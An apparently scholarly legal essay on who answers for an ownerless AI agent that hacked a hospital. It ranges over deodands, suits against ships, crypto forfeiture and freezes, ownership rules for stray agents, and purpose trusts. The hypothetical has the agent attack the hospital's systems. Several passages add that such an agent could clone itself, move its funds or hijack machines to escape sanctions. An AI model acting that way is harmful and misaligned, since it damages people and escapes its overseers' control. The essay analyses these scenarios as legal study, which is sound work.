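Historians disagree about how deodands began. The name suggests religion, and *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England* quotes a legal encyclopedia that presents the proceeds as alms to appease God's wrath. Jacob Finkelstein, an American scholar quoted by a law blogger in *Deodand* (2013), thought the practice almost certainly merged biblical and pre-Christian traditions. The Book of Exodus requires people to stone an ox that has killed someone and forbids eating its meat. The English practice was much less severe, because an owner who paid could normally keep the ox.

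The Wiltshire and Swindon History Centre's *The Work of the Wiltshire Coroner 1194 – 1943* accepts the religious origin but holds that the Normans turned the practice into income for the Crown. The Crown's later behavior fits this account. In 1377 the Commons complained that forfeitures were ruining shipowners and asked the king to exempt ships, but he offered only to consider individual cases.

There is also some evidence of deterrence. In 1272 a workman at a Bedfordshire church climbed into the belfry after two pigeons and fell to his death. The jury made a deodand of the ladder he had used, although he had not fallen from it. Officials also fined the local prior for taking the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury meant to punish the prior. The historian Teresa Sutton thinks it "quite possible" that the deodand began as compensation to the victim's family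 and only later became a forfeiture. Before the Norman Conquest, families could receive payment from a killer instead of taking vengeance.

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the best-known explanation in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that early law began with revenge on whatever had visibly done the harm, whether a slave, an ox or a falling tree. The original remedy was to surrender it, though the owner could keep it by paying to appease the victim. The rules remained after people forgot their origin in revenge, and lawyers invented more respectable reasons for them. Holmes traced noxal surrender, the deodand and parts of maritime law to this early form of revenge.

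Modern psychology gives Holmes some support. Wilson describes experiments by Geoffrey Goodwin and Adam Benforado in which people were more willing to accept a painful death for a shark that had killed someone than for an identical shark that had not. But the surviving English cases don't look much like revenge. Jurors who hated the ship that killed a boy would hardly have blamed the rocks. The legal historian Geoffrey MacCormack doubts that juries thought of the objects as evil at all. That is a good objection to using Holmes to explain fourteenth-century juries, but it doesn't refute his theory of how the practice began, since he expected later generations to use old rules for new purposes. MacCormack thinks there is too little evidence to settle how it began, which seems right.

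### Deodands for robots and algorithms

In 2015 the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford proposed a deodand for algorithms. She worried that technology companies would blame the complexity of their systems when something went wrong, according to TechRadar's *A Medieval law could stop the internet from ruining your life*. Under her proposal, if an algorithm wrecked someone's credit rating, its owner would have to pay the algorithm's value as a fine. TechRadar objects that it isn't clear how to value an algorithm. A court could use its replacement cost or its earnings, and the two figures might differ by millions of dollars.

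Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, focuses more on the victim's feelings. She imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience and one day starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and the programmers cannot explain it. She argues that it is most accurate to say that the robot caused the damage. A manufacturer or insurer might still pay for the windows, but the victim may also want satisfaction, meaning a public sign that the wrong against them has been set right. She suggests that the law could take the robot from its owner, as it sometimes takes a dangerous dog, or let the owner pay the robot's value instead. The most satisfying remedy might be noxal surrender, in which the owner hands the robot over to the victim, who may use or destroy it. Where losing the robot would be too harsh on the owner, a programmer could correct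 the robot's code or erase its memory.

Mulligan's argument depends on whether punishing a machine satisfies anyone. She cites research in which revenge satisfied people when the offender understood the reason for it, and other research in which revenge kept people dwelling on the offense. A robot may not recognize its wrong in a way that people appreciate, so she wants an official procedure to supply the recognition. In a 2021 study that Wilson describes, participants wanted to punish AI systems even though they believed punishment would not work. Ungless et al. (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which neither punishing the AI nor punishing a human in its place satisfies the public. The desire to punish is fairly well documented, but it is much less clear that acting on it would help.

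Wilson considers retribution a poor basis for governing AI, partly because AI systems lack the capacities that make blame appropriate. But he sees something close to punishment in "algorithmic disgorgement", an American remedy that requires a company to delete models it built with improperly obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission has used it against Cambridge Analytica and WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The remedy resembles the destruction of a guilty object, but it works only if there is a company that broke the law and can carry out the order.

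A financial version of the deodand would require no theory of blame. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers having each agent post cryptocurrency in advance as collateral for the harm it may do, with larger deposits from agents with poor reputations. An agent that caused harm would forfeit its own property, much as under the deodand, but the money would be for damages and would not have to be tracked down afterwards. This could work even after a deployer's death if the deposit stayed locked, but it would not cover harm by an agent that never posted one.

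### If a patient had died

A deodand requires a death, so the hospital's $10 million loss would not be enough. If a patient died because the agent brought down the hospital's systems, a jury could find that the agent caused the death without asking whether the founder had been careless or who owns the agent now. This is an advantage over suing the makers and deployers.

The jury would then have to decide what to forfeit. Anyone can download the underlying model for free, so the program alone might be worth little more than the manure heap. The server has some resale value, but it belongs to the hosting company. The agent's $3 million is the obvious target, but the money did not break into the hospital, just as the merchant's £50 did not drown his servant. The money is arguably a working part of the agent, because the agent needs it to pay rent and keep running. A modern statute would do better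 to state that an agent includes its wallet than to leave the question to a jury.

Collecting the money would be harder. An owner did not have to be guilty for the object to be forfeit, but collection usually depended on the owner paying its price. Otherwise officials had to seize the object, and in 1367 one shipowner apparently left town with his ship before a jury declared it forfeit. An agent could move its ether out of reach much faster. Leibo and colleagues add that an agent facing a sanction could clone itself and get new credentials. The state, like the hospital, could probably reach only the stablecoin. The threat of forfeiture also would not encourage the founder to be more careful, since the founder is dead.

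The state would keep whatever it collected. The patient's family could ask for a share, as the families from Sonning did, and the hospital would get nothing. Parliament could have changed this without abolishing the deodand. In 1841 a writer in the *Monthly Law Magazine* regretted that juries could not set aside part of the money for the bereaved. Noxal surrender would give the victim the agent and its wallet, but the agent has no owner to surrender them.

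The hospital would do better to sue the property itself, as claimants sue ships, if it could collect from the proceeds of its sale. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) mentions a theory that such suits descend from the deodand. It adds that modern courts use them to provide a remedy when the defendant is unknown or out of reach, and do not treat the object as responsible.

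## Suing ships and seizing crypto

Lawyers call a suit against property an action in rem, Latin for "against the thing". The court's power comes from having the property within reach, so the plaintiff does not have to find the owner first. Admiralty courts, which hear shipping disputes, have long relied on such suits because a shipowner may live on another continent and the ship may leave within days. *United States v. Ten Cases*, an old American admiralty case, quotes a writer named Benedict as saying that ships and goods are often "the only things within the reach of the courts". If an AI agent has $3 million and no owner, its money may likewise be the only thing a court can reach, though the money is much harder to hold than a ship.

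### How a ship becomes a defendant

Suppose a careless crew sinks a yacht by running a freighter into it. The yacht's owner immediately acquires a maritime lien, which is a right to payment out of the freighter's value. Nobody has to register the lien, and it stays attached to the freighter even if someone buys the ship without knowing about the collision.

In the United States, the yacht's owner files a complaint that names the freighter as the defendant. If the claim looks plausible, the court issues a warrant and a US marshal arrests the ship, typically by posting the papers on board, so that it cannot leave port. If the ship isn't released within 14 days, the plaintiff must publish a newspaper notice, addressed in effect to anyone in the world who might have a claim. The arrest itself is a fairly good way to notify the owner, who will soon hear that the ship has stopped earning money.

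Most owners put up a bond, and the ship sails while the lawsuit continues. Justice Joseph Story, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827), described such security as "a mere substitute for the thing itself". If no owner comes forward, the court sells the ship. The buyer gets it free of all earlier liens, and the creditors' claims transfer to the sale money. The court first pays the cost of keeping and selling the ship. It then pays crew wages, salvage and collision claims before the bank's mortgage, and the mortgage before most suppliers who gave credit after it. If the freighter sells for $3 million, with $200,000 in costs and $300,000 in unpaid wages, the owner of a $10 million yacht gets $2.5 million and the bank gets nothing.

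A procedure like this would give the hospital a defendant, a form of notice and some money to collect. Arresting a ship also stops it from doing more damage. But maritime liens secure only maritime claims, so the hospital has no lien on the agent unless a legislature creates one. Congress created a comparable procedure for internet domain names in 1999. Under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, a trademark owner who cannot find the person behind an infringing domain name can sue the name itself. In such a suit, the court can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages.

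A lien on crypto would be harder to design. Someone buying a freighter can ask about its history, but a trader who accepts ether has no easy way to learn that it once belonged to an agent that harmed someone. In the United States, the 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, which many states have adopted, generally let a good-faith buyer take a digital asset free of earlier property claims.

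### Why innocent owners lose their ships

*The Palmyra* arose under an 1819 statute that let courts condemn, or permanently take, a ship that had committed "piratical aggression". The *Palmyra* was an armed brig with a doubtful Spanish commission, and an American warship captured her in 1822 after her crew had plundered two other vessels. Her defenders argued that the government could not take her until it had convicted somebody of piracy. Justice Story disagreed. He accepted that a felon's goods went to the Crown only after a conviction, but wrote that under forfeiture statutes the thing is "primarily considered as the offender". He added that Congress had provided no punishment for the people who committed these acts, so if a conviction were necessary, no court could ever condemn a ship under the statute. The owners still got the *Palmyra* back, because the judges could not agree on the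 facts.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the government admitted that the ship's owners were innocent. The brig had left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage. Over the next several weeks, its captain, Joseph Nunez, stopped ships at sea and fired on several of them, sometimes apparently because he wanted to check his chronometer. He charged one Portuguese captain $20 for the shot he had fired at him.

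Story upheld the condemnation of the brig. He wrote that admiralty courts treat the vessel as the offender because this is "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong" or of compensating the victim. The owners got their cargo back because the 1819 statute mentioned only the vessel. A court dealing with an AI agent would have to decide whether its wallet is more like the ship or the cargo, much as a jury would have had to decide what to include in a deodand. Story also noted that maritime law reserves forfeiture for gross misconduct. The remedy for ordinary injuries is compensation, which is what the hospital wants.

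Lawyers still disagree about whether the ship is really the wrongdoer. Story called it the offender, but also "the best and surest pledge" for compensation, which makes it sound like security for someone's debt. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision caused by a harbor pilot, even though the owners were not personally to blame because New York law had required the ship to take a pilot. By 1960, in *Continental Grain Co. v. The FBL-585*, the Court was treating the ship's separate personality as a fiction it could disregard when inconvenient. Britain's House of Lords went further in *Republic of India v. India Steamship* (1998) and concluded that the owners are the real defendants in an action in rem.

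This seldom matters for ships, because nearly all of them have owners, but it matters for an ownerless agent. If the property is only security for its owner's debt, the claim fails when there is no owner. *The China* helps the hospital more, but even there a human made the mistake. Chief Justice John Marshall, whom Story quoted in the *Malek Adhel*, conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" and reasoned that a ship acts through her captain and crew. Because an agent has no crew, a court could hold its property liable only by treating the software's own conduct as a legal wrong, which no judge in these cases had to do.

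### What the government has to prove

Civil forfeiture applies Story's reasoning on land. The government sues property that it connects with a crime and becomes the owner if it wins. Under the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, federal prosecutors must show that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. They must prove that a crime occurred, but they don't have to convict or even identify the criminal. The simplest cases involve the proceeds of crime, such as stolen money. Only some federal crimes also allow forfeiture of property used to commit or facilitate them, and the government must then show a substantial connection between the property and the crime.

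The 2000 act lets innocent owners keep their property if they prove that they did not know about the crime, or that they did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out. A person who acquired the property later must have paid for it and had no reason to suspect anything.

The Constitution does not require an innocent-owner defense. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the police caught a man with a prostitute in a car that he owned jointly with his wife, Tina Bennis. Michigan took the car and gave her nothing for her half. The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture by five votes to four, relying partly on *The Palmyra*. State legislatures can therefore decide how far to protect innocent owners.

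The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits forfeiture. The Supreme Court held in *Austin v. United States* (1993) that the ban covers civil forfeitures that serve partly as punishment, and in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that it binds the states as well. A forfeiture is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the offense. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court barred the government from keeping $357,144 from a man whose crime was failing to report that he was taking it abroad. Taking $3 million from an agent that did $10 million of damage would hardly be disproportionate. In any case, someone with an interest in the money would have to object in court.

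### Who gets the money

Forfeited property belongs to the government, which may keep it, share it with police forces or give some of it to victims. A victim of a federal crime can petition the Justice Department for a share, known as remission, by documenting a financial loss that the crime directly caused. The department has wide discretion to refuse. Its rules measure the loss mainly by the value of the property taken, which works better for a robbery victim than for a hospital with repair bills and cancelled treatment. Victims may also have to wait until the government has won its case. CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York ordered the forfeiture of $674,469.58 on November 16, 2026, and that victims could then seek to recover their money.

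The largest crypto case so far has gone badly for people claiming to be victims. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice filed a civil forfeiture complaint against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. Prosecutors linked the coins to Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, whom they accused of running scams from forced-labor compounds. The complaint lists the bitcoin under the heading "The Defendants In Rem" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025).

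By March 2026 the department had rejected claims from lawyers for hundreds of alleged victims, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*. One reason was that the claimants had not linked their losses to these particular coins. One lawyer, Daniel Thornburgh, spent a week in Cambodia looking for documents that would prove that link and found very little. Victims' advocates fear that the coins will go into President Trump's Strategic Bitcoin Reserve.

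Chen, whom Cambodia sent to China in January 2026, is fighting the forfeiture through his lawyers. They object that the coins had not moved since 2020, but some of the frauds the government describes most specifically took place in 2021 and 2022. The coins were worth about $9 billion when ICIJ reported on them. At the bitcoin price of about $58,400 listed alongside CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026), they would be worth about $7.4 billion, roughly half their value when the case began.

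### Keys and issuers

A marshal can chain a ship to a dock, but nobody can move bitcoin without the private key, even with a court order. Investigators usually get the key by searching homes and devices, persuading the suspect to hand it over, or going to an exchange that holds its customers' keys.

None of these obviously explains the Prince Group seizure. According to Blockworks' *DOJ files record civil forfeiture against more than 127,000 BTC*, the coins came from "unhosted" wallets, whose owners keep their own keys. An unknown hacker had reportedly stolen the coins in 2020. They sat untouched until mid-2024, when they moved to new wallets. A Chinese agency has suggested that the US government was the hacker, and the Justice Department declined to tell ICIJ how it got the coins. So a government can sometimes take a huge sum in bitcoin from people who would not have given up the keys, but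 nobody outside the government can tell whether it could do the same to an AI agent.

Stablecoins are easier to stop. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in crypto from the exchange Binance, a theft that US investigators attribute to North Korea. Circle froze $823 million of its dollar token, USDC, and Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of its own, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*. The quick freezes also caught wallets that didn't belong to the hackers, as Daodu (2026) notes in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*.

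Freezing a token stops it from moving but does not transfer it to anyone. On November 23 the government sued for more than $1.1 billion in USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. Marquez explains in *Binance Hack* (2026) that Circle can freeze these tokens but has no technical means of sending them to the government, so it has agreed to issue replacements if a court orders the forfeiture. Tether can destroy frozen tokens and reissue them, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the crypto publication Unchained.

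The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says the government has helped to freeze, seize or return a total of over $2.9 billion. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) objects that this figure does not show how much Binance has received, which might be far less.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them. *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone, 2026) reports that about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the hackers in late November, and that at least $247 million had passed through mixers, which hide where coins came from. An Abu Dhabi court had given Binance a worldwide freezing order, but the order could not stop the hackers from using their own keys.

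Ether on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, is an exception because the network has a 12-member Security Council with emergency powers. After the Binance theft, Basis Desk reports, the council used a temporary software change, which needed nine members' approval, to move 8,425 ether out of the hackers' address without the key. Nobody froze any of the stolen ether on Ethereum itself.

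The GENIUS Act, a US law that President Trump signed in July 2025, will require the stablecoin issuers it covers to have the technology to seize, freeze, destroy or block their tokens. They will have to use it when they receive a lawful order that identifies the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision. The act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. It defines a lawful order as one under federal law, so a hospital with a judgment from a state court might still depend on other law or on the issuer's goodwill. The actions it requires do not include giving replacement tokens to a victim.

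Courts also need to be sure that crypto is something a person can own. English law traditionally divided personal property into objects someone can physically possess and rights someone can enforce by suing, such as a debt, and bitcoin is neither. The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, in force since December 2, 2025, provides that this alone does not prevent a digital thing from being property. English judges had already been treating bitcoin as property, so the act mostly removed doubt. It leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify and who owns them.

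Deciding who owns seized crypto can be harder than seizing it. British authorities hold more than 61,000 bitcoin from a fraud on Chinese investors. On October 12, 2026, the High Court ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' claims but did not decide who owns the coins, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026). Prosecutors in Tianjin want a Chinese court to confiscate the coins. U.Today's *UK Court Drops Key Ruling in Massive 61,000-Bitcoin Case* reports that about 16,000 victims may recover only their original investment with interest, without any share of the large rise in bitcoin's price.

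### Collecting the agent's $3 million

Civil forfeiture is a poor fit for the hospital's case. The agent earned its money by trading before the attack, so most of the $3 million is not the proceeds of hacking. Prosecutors' clearest claim would be to whatever the agent earned afterwards with the hospital's computers. They would also have to prove a crime, and if no human meant the agent to break in, a court might well find that nobody committed one.

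The hospital could use its default judgment against the founder's company instead. It should ask for a freeze before the agent has a reason to move its money. In August 2026, the exchange Bybit obtained an injunction that froze crypto from a $1.5 billion theft and covered holders Bybit could not name (Lagonsin, 2026, *Bybit sues North Korea over USD $1.5 billion theft*). With a similar order, the hospital could have the issuer freeze the $2 million in stablecoin at the agent's address. To be paid, the hospital would then need another order and an issuer willing and able to replace the tokens.

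To recover the $1 million in ether, the hospital needs the private key, which is on a rented server in a known company's building. A receiver for the dissolved company could ask the host for access, or investigators could get a warrant. If the key is in ordinary storage, they could copy it and transfer the ether before the agent does. If it is inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, they probably could not read it.

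A fair objection to forfeiture is that it leaves the agent running. Even with the stablecoin frozen, the ether would pay the server's rent for another 83 years. Losing all its money would eventually stop an agent that rents its server, but not one that runs on hijacked machines, and an agent short of funds might have more reason to hijack them. The threat of a freeze also gives anyone launching an agent a reason to have it hold ether from the start.

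Arresting a ship secures the money and stops the ship at the same time. To get the same result here, the hospital would need the host to disconnect the server while preserving everything on it. If the host wipes the server, the attack stops if no other copies of the agent exist, but the only key to $1 million is lost. If the server stays online while investigators look for the key, the agent can continue the attack or move the ether.

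## Giving an ownerless agent a new owner

Even if a court takes all of an ownerless agent's money, nobody is liable for what the agent does next. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes finding the agent a new owner. Fagan argues that the rules judges have long used to decide who owns newborn calves, wild animals and lost wallets can also keep AI agents under someone's ownership. The owner could then pay tax on the agent's earnings and damages for the harm it does, so lawmakers would not have to make the agent a legal person.

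### Disowning an agent to avoid tax

Fagan is partly answering Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg column *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Cowen pointed out that agents can create other agents, so some AI income may belong to no human or company. A government could let these agents work tax-free, "like honeybees do", but then people would have a reason to disown their agents.

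Suppose a firm's bookkeeping agent makes $100,000 a year in profit from outside customers. The firm owes $21,000 of that in US federal corporate tax. An identical agent with no owner pays no tax and can charge less. So the firm might program its agent to keep doing the firm's own books, deduct the cost of building it as a business expense, and then renounce ownership or sell it to a shell company. The firm would get free bookkeeping, and no money would change hands for the tax office to notice. Cowen adds that the problem grows as AI alignment improves, presumably because people will only let go of an agent they trust to keep serving them. He considers taxing the agents' labor directly, and perhaps a gift tax on people who benefit from it, but doubts that tax authorities could find or value such gifts.

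Existing law makes it harder to escape ownership than Cowen's column suggests. American tax rules already treat some people who put property in a trust as its owners if they keep enough control over it. Courts also don't always let owners abandon property. In *Pocono Springs Civic Association v. MacKenzie* (1995), a couple tried to abandon a worthless vacation lot to stop paying association fees, and a Pennsylvania court held that they still owned it. People can abandon most movable property, but a legislature could make an exception for AI agents. That exception would cover a firm that openly renounces its agent, but not one that hides its connection to the agent.

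A government can also tax an agent without finding its owner. *Taxation of Autonomous AI* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) proposes that the places where the AI's users are should levy the tax. *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* (Broughel) suggests that computing providers and payment companies collect a small fee on each transaction, though agents that use private hardware and crypto could avoid it. Neither tax would compensate a victim, so the hospital would still need someone to sue.

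### Parent, Inc. and its orphan

Under the rule of accession, a new thing goes to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected to. The owner of a cow owns her calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest on it. If the rule applied to AI, the owner of an agent would also own any agents it creates.

Fagan tests this on an imaginary company, Parent, Inc., which builds Orphan AI to search patent records for gaps where a new invention could link two existing ones. Parent's employees process the patent applications, since only a human can legally be an inventor, and Orphan AI markets the licenses. Parent also gives Orphan AI a general instruction to make a profit. Orphan AI then finds some inventions that Parent doesn't know about, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and sells medical diagnostic software based on them.

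Under present law the hypothetical would end there, because a corporation needs human directors, but Fagan supposes that legislatures have dropped this requirement. Orphan AI is clearly Parent's property. Ownership of Orphan, Inc. is harder to settle, and none of the traditional examples of accession quite fits. A calf needs its mother and a crop needs its soil, but a new agent can operate far from its creator and may not resemble it at all. Fagan thinks the nearest comparison is a product made from two people's materials, which goes to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI did most of the work but could have done none of it if Parent had not built it, so everything goes to Parent.

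Fagan concedes that one could argue the opposite, since David Hume suggested that the more independent part of a combined object might determine who owns the whole, which would favor Orphan. Fagan decides between the two by asking which rule makes society better off. Parent will spend less on developing useful agents if it may lose what they produce, and giving it only a share would also weaken its incentive to develop them.

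This is persuasive as long as Orphan, Inc. is making money and Parent wants to own it. If Orphan, Inc. had hacked a hospital instead, Parent's lawyers would cite Hume to argue that Parent doesn't own it. Fagan answers that a court could hold Parent strictly liable for what its creation does. That may be right, but then the liability rule protects the victim. Accession would mainly help by making Orphan, Inc.'s profits available to Parent's creditors.

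### Finders keepers

Accession doesn't work when nobody can tell where an agent came from. Fagan gives three examples. A creator may lose an agent that carries no identifying information, like a pet without a tag. An agent may create a second agent with no visible link to the first. Or someone may deliberately build an untraceable agent that supports itself from an anonymous crypto address.

He proposes assigning these by first possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. The rule usually applies to wild animals, including some that have escaped. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a New York court held that a man no longer owned his escaped sea lion when a fisherman caught it about two weeks later.

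If an ownerless agent is on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm, much as wild bees often go to the owner of the land where they nest. An agent on a large cloud service is more like an animal roaming open country, because a provider such as Amazon rents out the machine but has done nothing to attract the agent and does not control it. The new owner would then be the first person to take custody of the agent and get "decrypted access", meaning that they can read and operate its code. A specialist who captured an agent could sell it to someone with a better use for it.

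Fagan likes this test because it is easy to verify. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York case, the majority held that chasing a fox was not enough to own it. Fagan also allows for a rule that rewards close pursuit, but this would require a judge to decide which of several hackers had been closest.

When an agent would cost more to capture than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty to the first person who takes custody of it or, if it is harmful, destroys it. Fagan opposes making the state the owner by default. He argues that the state would control nothing until it had secured the agent, and without rivals it would have little reason to hurry. The state could still compete to capture the agent, and if it succeeded first, no one would collect the bounty.

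### Lost bitcoin, dead companies and derelict ships

A lawsuit in New York is already testing whether finders can keep crypto. An anonymous plaintiff, "Noah Doe", and two Wyoming companies want a court to declare that they own 39,069 dormant bitcoin addresses. According to Galaxy Research's *'Salmon Brothers' Client Sues to Claim Legal Ownership of Satoshi's Coins* (2026), the addresses held about 3.8 million bitcoin, worth $293.5 billion in May, some of which probably belong to Bitcoin's unknown creator. The plaintiffs rely on New York's lost-property statute, which can eventually make a finder the owner of unclaimed property. They gave the police USB drives listing the addresses and sent each address a tiny payment with a notice attached. Their unnamed expert valued each address at under $10, which would cut the waiting period from three years to one, although the median address holds 50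 bitcoin, worth nearly $4 million.

The plaintiffs don't have the private keys, so they couldn't move the coins even if they won. They could, however, show the judgment to an exchange if any of the coins turned up there. They would lose under Fagan's test because they have never controlled anything.

Their case also shows how easily a finder can mistake an inactive owner's property for abandoned property. Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026) notes that abandonment normally requires the owner to intend to give the property up. Someone who has not touched a wallet in ten years may be waiting for the price to rise. The plaintiffs dropped 424 addresses that showed activity. On November 16, 75 bitcoin moved from an address still on the list, according to EconoTimes' *New York Lawsuit Lists Bitcoin (BTC) Address That Sent 75 BTC* (2026), though nobody knows who moved them.

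Unclaimed-property statutes are more cautious. An American bank that loses touch with a customer, typically for three to five years, must hand the balance to the state, which keeps it for the owner to collect. A crypto exchange can do the same with a customer's coins. But these statutes depend on a bank or exchange holding the property, and an agent with its own private key doesn't need one. An agent that trades every day also wouldn't look dormant.

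When a company dissolves in England, whatever it still owns passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. The Crown can refuse property it doesn't want, such as a building that costs more to repair than it is worth. American states generally leave the property with the dissolved company until someone winds up its affairs, so under American law an agent whose creator has dissolved often still has an owner on paper. This weakens Fagan's suggestion, made in a footnote, that such an agent may be untraceable and so available to whoever claims it first.

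The law of salvage may be the best model, because it gives someone a reason to act quickly before anyone has settled who owns the property. A crew that rescues a derelict ship normally gets the right to hold it and claim a reward, rather than ownership. A court sets the reward according to the danger, the skill involved and the value saved. The crew can keep the ship only if the owner has given it up for good, and American courts are reluctant to find that this has happened. The SS *Central America* sank with a cargo of gold in 1857, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that the insurers who had paid for the loss had not abandoned their claims to the gold.

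Fagan's objection to state ownership is much weaker here. A government could settle who holds title by owning an untraceable agent by default, and still create competition by paying a reward to whoever brings it in.

### Debts, copies and break-ins

Fagan wants the new owner to be someone who can bear the agent's liabilities, but he does not work out whether these cover harm the agent did before its capture. Ordinarily they would not, because a person who takes over a machine has not wronged its earlier victims. The exception is when a lien or a special rule attaches the debt to the machine.

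Under a 1980 federal statute, the current owner of a contaminated site could have to pay for cleaning it up even if an earlier owner had caused the pollution. Buyers avoided old industrial land, and in 2002 Congress protected purchasers who investigate a site before buying it and take reasonable care of it afterwards. People would be just as reluctant to take over an agent that owes more than it holds if they inherited its debts. But if they didn't inherit them, a finder could keep the agent's money while the agent's victims got nothing. A court could avoid both results by limiting the new owner's debt to what the agent is worth and paying the finder a reward first, as it does with a salvaged ship.

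A more basic problem is that agents can be copied. Catching a fox keeps it from everyone else, but copying an agent leaves the original running. Two people could each get decrypted access to the same program on different servers, and each would have a fair claim to be first. In their essay on untethered agents, Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson describe an agent as a script that calls a language model, and the same script can call different models with different memories. They conclude that there is "no obvious thing that is the agent". A finder can possess the agent's crypto by moving it to an address whose key only the finder has. But owning one copy of the code gives no control over the others, so it would be harsh to hold the owner liable for what the other copies do.

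Bounties could make this worse. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid people for rat tails, and some residents cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Copying software is much easier than breeding rats, so a government that paid for each captured copy of an agent would encourage people to make more. It should pay only when a particular attack stops, and even then it would have to check that the claimant didn't start the attack.

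Rewarding people who capture ownerless agents might also encourage break-ins. Breaking into a server is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and breaking into a cloud account violates the provider's contract as well. Fagan acknowledges this and says that legislatures could change the rules to allow the capture of untraceable agents. But a hunter often could not tell whether an encrypted program had an owner until after breaking in. Hunters would be most tempted by the richest agents, and most of those have owners who would consider the capture theft.

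Governments used to license private captains, called privateers, to seize enemy ships in wartime. Before privateers could keep a captured ship, they normally had to bring it before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. A bounty system could likewise require a license before the break-in and a hearing afterwards, where an owner could object. Asking the hosting company for help would be simpler, since it already has the machine.

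### Who would take the founder's agent?

The founder's company built the trading agent, so under the doctrine of accession, the company also owns any copies or new programs the agent makes. Once the dissolved company has paid its debts, what is left belongs to its shareholders. The founder was the only shareholder, so her shares would go to her heirs, or to the state if she had none. A stranger who copied the private key and took the $3 million would probably be stealing from the company.

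If the heirs had known about the agent before the attack, they would have had good reason to claim it. They could have had someone appointed to wind up the company, located the server and collected at least the stablecoin. They might have switched the agent off, or kept it running and become responsible for supervising it. If their carelessness had then allowed it to attack the hospital, the hospital would have had living people to sue.

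After the attack, the heirs have little to gain from recovering the company's assets. The company owes the hospital $10 million and has $3 million, so whatever they recovered would go to the hospital, though as shareholders they would not have to make up the missing $7 million. Under a salvage rule, a specialist might recover the assets instead, in return for a reward. If a court set the reward at 20 percent and the specialist recovered everything, the specialist would get $600,000 and the hospital $2.4 million. If the key is inside a trusted execution environment, the specialist might recover only the stablecoin, and the reward would fall to $400,000.

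Fagan would probably give control of the agent to the hosting company, because he makes an exception for a cloud host that can easily isolate or delete a harmful agent. The host would be less willing to accept ownership if it came with a $10 million debt, and might delete the agent, along with the key to the ether, to avoid a dispute.

All of this would work better if someone took charge of the agent before it did any damage. When the attack began, a public register had listed the founder's company as dissolved for a year. The host had the company's name on the account, but no law required anyone to check it against the register.

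## Purpose trusts and the human trustee

A founder can put her AI agent and its money into a trust so that someone takes over the agent when she dies. The trustee then owns both, and anyone the agent harms has someone to sue. Trusts normally hold property for people, so she would need a purpose trust, a less common kind that holds property for a stated purpose.

### Why a trust normally needs a beneficiary

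Suppose a grandmother gives a bank $100,000 to hold for her grandson until he is 25. She is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. The bank legally owns the money and can invest it, but must use it only for him. If the bank fails, its own creditors can't take the fund. If the bank spends the money on itself, the grandson can sue to make it pay the money back.

Without a beneficiary, there may be nobody to bring that lawsuit. The law firm Ogier (2021) gives this as the reason for the traditional rule that a trust needs at least one beneficiary. In the leading English case, *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, Ann Cracherode had left money to the bishop to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choice. The bishop was willing to do it, but in 1804 the judge held the trust void because "there must be somebody" in whose favor a court could order performance.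 Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805, and her relatives took the money. If she had written "charity", the gift would probably have survived, because the Attorney General can sue to enforce charitable trusts.

The rule also defeated a much more businesslike trust. In 1945 Lord Astor's family put nearly all the shares of the company that owned the *Observer* newspaper into a trust for purposes such as good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. In *Re Astor* (1952) the court held that the trust failed, both because nobody could enforce it and because its purposes were too vague.

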